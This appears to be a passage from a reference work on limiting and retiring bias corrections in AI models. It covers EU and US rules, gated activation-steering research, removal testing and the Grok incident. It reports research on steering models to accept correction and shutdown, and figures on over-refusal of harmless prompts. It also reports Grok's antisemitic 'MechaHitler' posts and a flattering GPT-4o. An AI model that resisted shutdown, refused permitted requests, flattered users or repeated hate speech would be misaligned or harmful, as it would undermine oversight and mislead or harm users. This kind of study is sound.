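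The sensitive categories include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, according to the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. They don't include sex or age, so a developer checking whether a model favours women doesn't need this permission, although ordinary data protection rules still apply.

Under Article 4a(1), the provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive data only in exceptional cases, and only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. It must also meet six conditions:

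- **Alternatives:** other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- **Security:** technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art protection, such as replacing names with codes.
- **Access:** only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- **Sharing:** no other party receives the data or gains access to it.
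- **Deletion:** the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- **Records:** the provider writes down why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Article 4a(2) extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models, which can include chatbots and image generators. The same conditions apply, and the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A hiring model that marks down one ethnic group clearly meets this requirement, but it is less certain that an image generator that draws too few Black surgeons does.

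This wider permission doesn't require anyone to look for bias. The rules for high-risk systems do require providers to detect and correct it, but the Omnibus postponed those rules. For AI in certain regulated products, they now apply from August 2028, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). Providers are already allowed to use sensitive data to prepare for them.

EDRi, a digital rights group, objects that the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked for the use of such data to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text kept the words "strictly necessary" and applied the old conditions to the new users, so the main change is that more organisations can use the permission.

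All these conditions limit only the data. Article 4a does not restrict how strong a correction may be, which requests it may affect, or how long it may last. A company could meet every condition and still release an image generator that draws the founding fathers as Black.

The deletion rule may make a later review harder. Suppose a company uses applicants' ethnic origin to correct a hiring model in 2027, then deletes the data as required. To check in 2029 whether the model still needs the correction, it will have to collect new data and justify using it again. Tests using matched résumés that differ only in the name, as in the experiments described earlier, avoid much of this difficulty because they don't require any real applicant's ethnic origin. Where such a test works well enough, the first condition rules out using the sensitive data.

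### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has used its buying power to discourage some corrections. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** models should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy first and admit uncertainty.
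- **Ideological neutrality:** developers should not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market, so it affects only what agencies buy and places no requirements on developers without federal customers.

Its first example is the Gemini pictures, although it doesn't name Google. It describes a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because developers had "trained" it to put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. The public evidence doesn't establish that training was the cause, and a hidden instruction may have been responsible instead.

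In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. New contracts for language models must require compliance with both principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must ask every vendor for:

- its policy on acceptable use;
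- a summary document about the model, the system or its data;
- guidance for users; and
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency that wants more information can ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. It can also ask what a vendor changed to comply with other governments' rules, which could include corrections made under the EU's AI Act. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor pays for removing the model.

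The guidance doesn't mention the Gemini case, and it applies only loosely to image generators, the type of product that failed. Agencies buying them need to use the guidance only "where practicable", and only to decide which documents to request.

The guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise, but it contains no provision for vendors to set end dates for their corrections.

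#### A steer of its own

Critics object that the policy replaces one political influence on AI with another. Axios noted in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) that companies would now have to consider the administration's wishes when deciding what their models may produce. *How Trump's AI Policy Promotes Ethnonationalism* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises the law professor Spencer Overton's argument that the administration treats work on algorithmic bias as an ideological threat, and that models left alone reproduce racial inequality.

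The order's wording supports part of this objection. It gives DEI as its only example of an ideological dogma, and its definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". That phrase covers a diversity prompt that adds women to images of surgeons as well as one that adds Black men to images of the founding fathers. The neutrality principle applies only to judgments that developers encode intentionally, so a developer might break it by correcting a model that draws only male surgeons because of its training data, even though the uncorrected model doesn't break it.

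The budget office softened this a little. Its version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". Vendors can also satisfy the principle by disclosing the judgments they build in, for example by showing the system prompt. A company could probably keep a prompt that makes depictions of surgeons more diverse if users could easily see it. The truth-seeking principle describes the Gemini failure well and is neutral on diversity.

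The policy's influence on developers will depend on how agencies check compliance. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak review of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable", and the guidance sets no minimum score for models on any test of bias or accuracy.

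## Limiting a correction to the cases that need it

The EU's data rules and the US purchasing policy don't specify which requests a correction should affect or how strong it should be. A developer has to decide both before release, and can use the *Paradise* factors as a guide to what to check.

### From legal factors to release tests

A few works come close to this idea. The nearest is the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from the technology panel (TAP) at IPCO, the British office that oversees official surveillance. It lists questions about proportionality for each stage of an AI model's life, but it assesses whole models rather than corrections to them. Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* applies a human rights test of legality, legitimacy and necessity to government action on AI. Ho and Xiang use narrow tailoring to assess whether debiasing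 is lawful.

The tests below are this reference's own analysis, because a search found no scholar or developer who had turned the legal factors into release tests for a model correction. No law requires a private developer to run them.

| Legal factor | What a court asks a government | What a developer could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of a problem | Has it identified specific discrimination? | Measure the uncorrected model on a fixed set of requests and save the results |
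| Goal tied to the right population | Does the number match the relevant labour market? | State a target range, its source and the requests it covers |
| Necessity | Would a workable alternative do? | Try milder corrections first and record why each fell short |
| Fit | Does the measure cover too much or too little? | Define when the correction acts, then count wrong actions and missed cases separately |
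| Flexibility | Does it make exceptions where it would make no sense? | List the exceptions and write test requests for each |
| Burden on others | Who loses, and how much? | Compare results with and without the correction for users who didn't need it |

Suppose an image model draws only men as surgeons. Before correcting it, the developer would generate a few hundred portraits from neutral prompts, count the men and women, and save the result as a starting measurement, which North Carolina lacked. If the developer accepted only evidence gathered before the correction, as American courts generally do, they couldn't release it first and look for a justification later.

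"More diversity" is too vague a goal to test, and the US Supreme Court criticized Harvard's diversity goals for the same reason. A developer can test a goal such as "women in 30% to 50% of surgeon portraits", and can use the upper limit to detect overcorrection. The right source for the range depends on the purpose of the correction.

The search for milder alternatives needs a definition of "milder", which could mean easier to undo or less damaging to other behaviour. A written instruction is easy to undo and did comparatively little damage in the tests by Yang and colleagues, so it is a sensible first attempt. It isn't a workable alternative if it fails to correct the output, as happened with instructions in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments. For historical pictures, another option is to add retrieved facts to the prompt.

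European law offers a model for exceptions. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases about employers that preferred women over equally qualified men. In *Kalanke*, the EU's Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference. In *Marschall*, it accepted a preference with a "saving clause", which let reasons specific to an individual man outweigh the preference. An image generator might have a similar clause, under which a named person, a particular historical setting or the user's own description always overrides the diversity prompt.

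To measure how much the correction harms other responses, the developer needs test requests that have nothing to do with surgeons, including some in other languages. A cross-effect matrix can show which behaviours are most at risk.

### A hypothetical gate in numbers

Fit is the factor that a gate can improve most directly. A hypothetical image service receives 10,000 requests. In 9,000, such as "a surgeon", the user leaves open who should appear. The other 1,000, such as "the founding fathers", fix who the people are. The gate correctly exempts 95% of the fixed requests from the correction but wrongly exempts 4% of the open ones.

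| Set-up | Wrong actions | Missed cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0 | 9,000 |
| Correction without a gate | 1,000 | 0 |
| Correction with the gate | 50 | 360 |

The gate prevents 950 wrong actions and causes 360 misses. It is an improvement unless a miss is more than 2.6 times as bad as a wrong action (950 / 360).

For an image generator, a single wrong action is probably worse than a single miss, because it gives a false picture to someone who asked for something specific. A miss leaves a picture of a male surgeon, which is plausible on its own. The harm from misses comes from the pattern across thousands of pictures, and the correction has already changed 8,640 of them. In hiring, a miss may be worse than a wrong action, because a qualified applicant can lose an interview.

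The strictest gate isn't necessarily best. Suppose another gate exempts 99% of the fixed requests and 15% of the open ones. It causes only 10 wrong actions but misses 1,350 cases. Compared with the first gate, it prevents 40 wrong actions but adds 990 misses, which is worthwhile only if a wrong action is at least about 25 times as bad as a miss.

The share of a gate's corrections that are wrong depends on the mix of requests as well as on the gate. If a publisher of history textbooks sends 8,000 fixed requests and 2,000 open ones, the original gate wrongly alters 400 pictures and misses 80 that need correction. Those 400 are 17% of the pictures it alters, compared with 0.6% in the first example. A developer who tests a gate only on the average user's requests could badly misjudge how it will work for a particular customer.

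### Gates that read the activations

OpenAI's gate for DALL·E 3 was a written condition in ChatGPT's instructions. A gate can also work inside the model, by checking the activations before changing them. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method known as CAST, which adds a switch to the usual steering formula:

h' = h + f(s) × αv

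f(s) = 1 if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here s measures how closely the activations h align with a condition vector, a direction learned from examples of the requests that should trigger the correction. If s exceeds the threshold θ, the model receives the full steering vector; otherwise, the activations stay unchanged. In some layers, the correction instead applies when s is below θ.

Lee and colleagues used this to make models refuse harmful requests. They tested it on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones:

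| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8%, 90.7% | 0.0%, 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1%, 86.2% | 5.2%, 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3%, 83.3% | 1.0%, 2.4% |

Without the gate, the same steering vector made the models refuse harmless prompts as well. The method needs no retraining, and most of the experiments take under an hour to repeat, with most of that time spent searching for a good threshold.

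Changing the threshold θ to reduce wrong actions increases misses, and vice versa. Lee and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score, a standard measure that gives both errors the same weight. A developer who thinks wrong actions are worse than misses should choose a different threshold.

CAST works less well when requests that need correcting resemble those that don't. A model restricted to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions, because hate speech is further in meaning from everything else. Requests for "three construction workers" and "three founding fathers" may be hard to separate because they are similar in meaning.

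#### A gate for social bias

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, applied the idea to stereotypes. A small classifier reads the activations just before the model answers, and the debiasing vector acts only if the classifier judges a biased answer more likely than not. They tested it on BBQ, a set of questions like the earlier one about a grandfather and grandson booking an Uber:

| Model | Accuracy, no steering | Accuracy, steering always on | Accuracy, steering with the gate |
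| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.60% | 52.84% | 74.02% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.00% | 62.21% | 90.22% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.22% | 59.76% | 73.43% |

On Llama 3, constant steering almost eliminated the bias score on ambiguous questions but made the model less accurate than it was without steering. This is probably because the vector came from examples in which the unbiased answer was "not enough information". Applied to every question, it would push the model towards that answer even when the question gave enough evidence to answer. The self-debiasing prompt had this effect on GPT-4o.

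These results overstate how well the gate works, because Li and colleagues trained the classifier mostly on BBQ, so it had already seen many of the test questions. On UNQOVER, a set it hadn't seen, Llama 3's accuracy still rose from 20.84% to 58.01%. When the model wrote free text about social groups, however, its bias score barely changed, from 19.38 to 19.22 on a scale of 0 to 100. The gate didn't affect Llama 3's scores on three sets of unrelated science questions.

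#### Gates that vary the strength

A gate need not be a simple switch. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) introduces a method, DSAS, that sets the strength of the correction according to how strongly a detector picks up the unwanted behaviour. The A-PSR method from SteerScope also adjusts its strength as the model writes. Its inventors, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had noticed that a written instruction changes the activations strongly at some words and hardly at all at others. They trained their method to imitate this:

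h' = h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

The learned numbers w and b determine how much steering each word or part of a word receives. If w·h + b is zero or less, the method does nothing there. The method's imitation of prompting compared well with real prompting on two of three benchmarks, but Yang and colleagues found more damage to other abilities in broader tests. The method also needs more training examples than average-difference steering to approach its full effect.

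Even a well-timed correction can change more of the activations than necessary. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) added two further gates that work on each number in the activations separately. One permanently excludes numbers that carry no reliable information about the unwanted behaviour. The other compares each remaining number's current value with its usual values in toxic and non-toxic text, and changes it only if it looks more typical of toxic text.

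Each method had to stay within fixed limits on lost ability. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and a knowledge score could fall by at most 3%. DSAS alone reduced Gemma 3 4B's toxic responses from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding the two gates reduced them to 0.48%. On the smaller Qwen 3 1.7B, toxic responses fell from 6.42% to 4.06% with DSAS alone and to 2.32% with the gates. The best Gemma result came with nearly all the permitted loss of knowledge, with a score of 0.569 against a minimum of 0.568.

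The second gate's threshold is also set as if toxic and harmless text were equally common. If only one passage in ten is toxic, the gate should act only when the evidence favours toxicity by more than nine to one, but the tested version acts when the evidence favours toxicity at all. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold for services with mostly harmless traffic, but leave the tests to later work.

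### Directions trained to protect other behaviour

Gates limit when a correction acts. A developer can also redesign the steering direction so that it does less harm when it does act. In one test by Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, steering Qwen2.5 7B to accept correction and shutdown more readily also made it comply with more harmful requests, up from 28.7% to 45.0%. OPIUM starts from the original vector and adjusts it to minimise a loss with two parts:

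loss = D(wanted) + λ × D(protected)

D(wanted) covers prompts where the correction should work. It measures how far the activations in a later layer are from those the original vector produced. D(protected) covers prompts where the model should behave as before, and measures the distance from the unsteered activations. A higher λ gives more weight to protection. For the shutdown vector, the procedure used 64 prompts and took a few minutes.

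Aravindan and colleagues also used OPIUM to repair a vector that made models refuse too much. The harmless prompts in this test were ones that resemble harmful requests:

| Set-up | Qwen2.5 7B, harmless prompts fully answered | Qwen2.5 7B, harmful prompts answered | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless prompts fully answered | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 56.29% | 32.50% | 43.71% | 25.31% |
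| Refusal vector | 38.36% | 14.06% | 38.99% | 15.31% |
| OPIUM | 61.32% | 27.50% | 41.01% | 20.31% |

On Qwen, OPIUM more than restored the harmless answers but erased almost three quarters of the safety gain. On Llama, it erased half the gain and recovered less than half of the lost answers. Lowering α might produce a similar compromise with less work, so it is the obvious alternative to test first. A developer would also have to repeat OPIUM for every new vector.

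In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the steered component of one layer with a wider version in which fewer units are active at once. They train the replacement to produce the wanted behaviour while preserving the protected behaviour when steering is on, and to match the original model when steering is off. Ordinary steering methods can then use the replacement.

The steering was again meant to make the model accept correction. On Gemma 3 4B, one steering method raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11.44% to 42.46%, and the replacement lowered it to 14.42% with almost no loss of the wanted effect. On the 12B version, steering raised the rate from 10.92% to 34.97%, and the replacement lowered it to 12.91%. The tests used three sets of harmful requests that were not used in training, so the protection extended beyond familiar prompts.

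Yu and colleagues also tested OPIUM on the original models. It kept harmful compliance on Llama 3.1 8B at 17.41%, close to the unsteered 17.16%. Compliance on Gemma 3 4B still reached 38.85%, so protection that works on one model can largely fail on another.

STR protects better on Gemma, but it requires training and permanently changes the model, so it is harder to undo than a vector. Both methods protect only the behaviour the developer supplies examples of. None of these experiments involved debiasing, so a developer who wanted to protect historical accuracy from a diversity correction would have to supply historical prompts and test the result.

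### Choosing the strength

Once a developer has a direction and a gate, they still have to choose the steering strength, α. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a classifier first decides whether a request concerns shutdown. If it does, the system tries up to five strengths and uses the smallest that changes the response enough. This rule closely resembles the legal idea of the least intrusive means. The model is tiny, but the rule would work for a larger one.

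Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, started from the damage instead. They studied misleading cues, such as a user who suggests the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For each model they tried seven strengths and chose the one that repaired the most cue-induced errors while preserving at least 90% of the answers that the model had got right despite the cue. The last column here is calculated from the two before it:

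| Model | Chosen α | Errors repaired | Correct answers preserved | Share of errors needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 20.1% | 94.8% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.25 | 15.7% | 92.8% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 14.6% | 97.7% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.1 | 13.2% | 90.4% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 7.4% | 96.4% | 33% |

The best steering strength (α) for Gemma was 80 times the best for Llama, so a developer can't reuse one model's value for another.

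Whether a 90% limit protects a model's accuracy depends on how common the errors are. In Mistral, the correction spoiled 9.6% of correct answers and repaired 13.2% of errors. It would therefore spoil more answers than it repaired unless the cue had misled Mistral in at least 42% of these cases.

Steering also does harm on prompts without a misleading cue, where the steered models kept 94% to 98% of their correct answers. If 500 of 10,000 questions contain a cue that misled the model, and the other 9,500 contain no cue and were answered correctly, steering would fix only about 100 answers at the best repair rate and ruin 190 at the smallest loss rate. This is a good reason to try gated steering, which Gupta and colleagues name as a natural next step.

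A developer could combine the two selection rules by finding the smallest α that reaches the goal, then rejecting the correction if that α loses more answers than the limit allows. The developer should set the limit both as a percentage and as a number of lost answers in realistic traffic.

### Objections to borrowing the legal tests

#### No neutral baseline

Courts can compare a contractor's hiring with the pool of qualified firms. Much of a model's output has no equally natural benchmark, and the uncorrected model can't serve as one. Weerts and colleagues argue that lawyers who class debiasing as preferential treatment often wrongly assume that the data, model or decision process was neutral to begin with.

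The developers of Breeze, a dating app, wanted to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as everyone else. They asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether this would be preferential treatment. The institute said it would not, and that Breeze was obliged to act. If the institute was right, we can't tell whether a correction went too far by measuring how far it moves a model from its original behaviour.

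A release test needs a declared baseline, but the baseline doesn't have to be neutral. A developer can state which baseline it chose and rerun the test with the main alternative. For example, a correction for pictures of surgeons could be tested against equal numbers of men and women, and then against the proportions in the profession. If it passes both tests, the choice of baseline makes no practical difference. If it passes only one, the developer has to defend a value judgement in public. Some tests avoid this dispute. Who signed the Declaration of Independence is a matter of record, and two résumés that differ only in the name should get the same decision.

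#### The developer judges its own case

Unlike a government, which has to persuade an independent court over an opponent's objections, a developer defines the problem, writes the test and grades the result itself. The developer also has commercial reasons to be lenient, as OpenAI's choice of prompt rewriting for DALL·E 3 showed.

Outside scrutiny is the obvious remedy. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends requiring companies that provide or deploy AI models to gather information about fairness. For a single correction, the developer could set the pass mark before running the tests, then publish the correction, the test requests and the failures. It could also pay an outside team to argue against release, using requests the developer hasn't seen.

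This only partly replaces a court, since the developer can still ignore the critics. Publication also carries a legal risk, because records of how an uncorrected hiring model treated each group could help a rejected applicant sue, whichever group the bias favored. The risk is much smaller for an image generator, so that is a better place to start.

#### A gate can be biased

A gate is a model or an instruction to one, so it can have the same faults as the model it controls. Li and colleagues trained their classifier to detect bias using answers that match familiar stereotypes, so it may not react when a model favours women in hiring. They acknowledge that a simple classifier may miss more complex biases and that their example pairs may not represent every real bias. The first step of the two-stage method for difference awareness had a similar fault.

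A good average can hide a higher error rate in one group. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 fixed requests in the hypothetical example concern European history and 400 concern African history, and that 10 of the gate's 50 wrong actions affect the European requests and 40 affect the African ones. The gate still exempts 95% of fixed requests overall, but it spoils 1.7% of the European requests and 10% of the African ones.

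The remedy is to count wrong actions and misses separately for each group, region and language, and to set a limit for each. A developer can also change one word in a request, such as "French" to "Nigerian", and check that the gate's decision changes only when it should. Small groups are less of a problem here than they were in court, because a developer can write as many test requests as it needs.

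## Testing whether a correction is still needed and removing it

A correction can pass every test before release and still become unnecessary, often because a newer model no longer has the original problem. A developer can check with a removal test, running the model with and without the correction to see whether the problem returns. The developer can do this on a private copy while users keep the corrected model. Congress couldn't safely run such a test on preclearance, because suspending it might have exposed voters to discrimination.

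### Running a removal test

The test uses the current model, not the one for which the developer wrote the correction. It has six steps:

1. Write down what counts as a failure and how large a rise in the failure rate would be acceptable.
2. Set up two versions of the model that differ only in the correction.
3. Run both on the requests that originally led the developer to add the correction.
4. Run both on fresh requests, including some that the correction should not affect.
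5. Score the outputs without telling the scorers which version produced them.
6. Compare both the failure rates and the side effects.

The original requests show whether the old problem returns in its most familiar form, but measuring how common it is requires new ones. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the model failed some of the original requests partly by chance and would do better on a second try even if nothing had changed. A newer model may also have seen the original requests in training, especially if the developer published them.

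If the problem returns without the correction, but the correction also spoils many unrelated answers, the developer should try narrowing it before deciding whether to keep or delete it.

Testing corrections one at a time can give misleading results when they overlap. If two instructions both discourage stereotypes, removing either one changes nothing because the other still works. A developer who tested them separately might then delete both and bring the problem back.

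Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes something close to a removal test. Because its Opus 4.7 model tended to write at length, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April 2026. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance with the instruction in place, for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

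The experiment measured the instruction's side effects, but Anthropic did not report how much longer the answers became without it. Anthropic also said that the instruction caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes, which is another reason to test corrections together as well as individually.

### How many requests the test needs

A non-inferiority test checks whether one option is worse than another by more than a stated margin. Here it asks whether removing the correction raises the failure rate by more than the developer can accept. The approximate number of requests for each version is:

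n = (a + b)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the failure rate, assumed to be the same for both versions, and d is the margin. The value of a limits the risk of wrongly approving the removal. At a one-sided level of 5%, a is 1.645, and a removal that raised the true failure rate by the full margin would pass about 5% of the time. The value of b sets the test's power, which is the probability that a removal passes when it makes no difference to the failure rate. For 80% power, b is 0.842.

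Suppose the corrected model fails on 5% of requests and the developer will accept a rise of less than 2 percentage points. The calculation is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470

The developer therefore needs about 1,470 requests for each version. Halving the margin roughly quadruples that number, and rare failures call for much smaller margins:

| Failure rate | Margin | Requests for each version |
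| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2 points | 1,470 |
| 5% | 1 point | 5,870 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 4,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 49,400 |

These figures assume independent requests, so ten prompts repeated 147 times each would not substitute for 1,470 different ones. Giving both versions the same requests can reduce the number needed, because neither version can get harder requests by chance. If the two versions' pass-or-fail results differed on only 4% of requests, about 620 requests would be enough.

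The test can reject a removal even when the increase in failures is within the margin. If removing the correction raised the true failure rate from 5% to 6%, which is within the margin, the removal would pass only about a third of the time. A developer who wants to approve such removals more reliably needs a larger test.

#### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out zero difference. A test on very few requests can rarely do so, so a developer could use one to make almost any correction look unnecessary.

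A better question is how large an increase the data still allow. The upper limit in these invented results is the observed increase plus 1.645 times its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance:

| Requests for each version | Failures with the correction | Failures without it | Upper limit on the increase | Within a 2-point margin? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 11.1 points | No |
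| 1,470 | 74 | 90 | 2.5 points | No |
| 1,470 | 74 | 81 | 1.8 points | Yes |

None of the three differences is statistically significant, but only the last result supports removing the correction. In the first result, failures doubled, and the true increase could be as large as 11 points.

Small increases can also add up. Five removals that each added 1.5 points would all be within the margin, but together they would raise the failure rate from 5% to 12.5%. The developer should therefore also set a fixed ceiling on the failure rate that applies however many corrections are removed.

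### Instructions dropped when a new model arrived

Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts for its Claude apps, though not for Claude Code (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). Outsiders can therefore often see when Anthropic removes an instruction.

The clearest case is the change from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4. The Claude 3.7 system prompt contained several "hot-fixes", short instructions against known mistakes, such as one telling the model to count letters step by step. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, found that the Claude 4 prompt contained none of them. When he asked Claude 4 how many Rs are in "strawberry", it answered correctly without the instruction. He concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly trained the new model to avoid these mistakes. One question is too little to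 test whether the hot-fixes were still needed, but his explanation is plausible.

The new prompt also added a hot-fix, an instruction for Claude not to open its answers with flattery. Breunig linked it to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become too flattering about a month earlier, which was probably too late for Anthropic to address the problem in training.

Claude Code's prompt went through a similar process when the Sonnet 4.5 model arrived. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the versions before and after. The update removed 26 lines and added 7, and some of the old hot-fixes seemed to have been built into the model.

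Anthropic made a much larger cut in July 2026, removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5 and Fable 5 with "no measurable loss" on its coding tests, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). One old rule told the model to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic had accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, for example when complicated code needed a longer explanation. The replacement tells the model to match the style of the surrounding code.

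"No measurable loss" is only as reassuring as the tests behind it, and Anthropic did not say how many tests it ran or how small a loss they could have detected. Coding tests might also miss other problems that the deleted lines had prevented. Anthropic's experience with the word limits three months earlier shows that a narrow set of tests can miss a loss that a broader set finds.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns customers that detailed instructions written for earlier models can make the newer model's output worse. It advises them to consider removing such instructions if the model does better without them.

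### What can remain after removal

If Breunig is right, Anthropic moved the Claude 3.7 corrections from the prompt into the weights, where they are much harder to undo, rather than retiring them. In a removal test, the problem would stay away without the instruction, but this would show only that the model no longer needs the instruction, not that a model trained without any correction would be free of the original bias or mistake.

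Where a correction acts therefore affects both how to test it and what a developer has to clean up afterwards:

| Where the correction acts | How to run the model without it | What can remain after removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt or prompt rewriter | Delete the text in a test copy | Old text elsewhere in the code, and corrected outputs saved for training |
| Activation steering | Set the strength to 0 | Corrected outputs saved for training |
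| Adapter | Detach it | Corrected outputs saved for training |
| Fine-tuning | Use a copy saved before it, or train a comparison copy | The effect itself, in every model built on the corrected weights |
| Training data | Train a comparison model on different data | The same examples, if later models reuse them |

Comparing a model with and without a correction is hardest when the correction was made in training, because a copy saved before fine-tuning differs in other ways too. Training a second copy without the correction isolates its effect better but costs much more. A developer could instead train two smaller models, one with the correction and one without, but the larger model may behave differently.

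Removing the cause of a habit may not remove the habit, as OpenAI found when the goblin habit reappeared in GPT-5.5 and required a new instruction in Codex. The effect of a debiasing reward could persist in the same way if a developer trained the model's successor on its answers.

Developers could control this kind of inheritance more easily by labelling the outputs they save for training with the corrections that were active at the time. If they later retired a correction, they could find the affected examples and remove or rebalance them. Searching by content is less reliable because many corrections leave no distinctive word to search for.

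Some developers might add a second correction to counteract the first. This can be quicker than retraining, but it leaves two interventions to maintain instead of none, and the second may overshoot or have its own side effects.

### The return of Grok's old instructions

A developer who wants to remove an instruction has to delete every copy of it. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users of the social network X when they mention it in a post. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about a Jewish surname and called itself "MechaHitler", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

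In an apology quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a code update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. It said the update had brought back old instructions that it no longer meant to use, and had been active for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments, which included removing parts of the text, and identified three lines as the main cause. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines had made Grok reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

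*Groks instructies*, a personal web page that reproduces xAI's full statement, lists eleven restored instructions. Several look like ordinary corrections, such as telling Grok to avoid stating the obvious and to make clear when it is guessing. If xAI's account is right, the company had stopped using these instructions but left them where an update could reactivate them. The update didn't change the underlying model, so testing only when xAI introduced a new model would not have caught the problem.

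#### The newer instruction

Reporters had noticed a different change, a line xAI had recently added to Grok's system prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well supported. NPR linked Grok's behaviour to this line and reported that xAI removed it on Tuesday 8 July. In its later statement, xAI blamed the old instructions and didn't mention the new one. Some coverage confuses the two. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, for instance, describes the outdated text in words much closer to the newer line.

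Reports disagree about when xAI added the line. NPR and *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) date it to the weekend, but in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI dates it to Monday. If xAI added the line at the weekend, Grok used it for at least a day before the worst of the episode, which suggests that the line wasn't enough by itself. If xAI added it on Monday, the two changes may have been only hours apart, so their timing can't separate their effects.

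Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, doubted that the new line was responsible. He said a change in training was more likely in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, published before xAI's explanation. But xAI said that no other service using its models was affected, and Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that people could still use Grok privately while its public account was frozen. A fault in the shared model should have appeared in private conversations too, although they may have contained less extremist material for Grok to copy.

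Training and instructions could both have contributed, since an instruction can only bring out behaviour the model can produce. The two sets of instructions could also have reinforced each other. To find out, xAI could have run Grok on the same threads with neither set, with each alone and with both. xAI described its experiments but gave no figures and did not say whether the newer line was present.

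The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI had removed the newer line, the permission, from Grok 3's prompt but included it for Grok 4, which was released that week. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that the line was still there after further changes in mid-July. Either xAI didn't consider the line a cause, or it accepted the risk.

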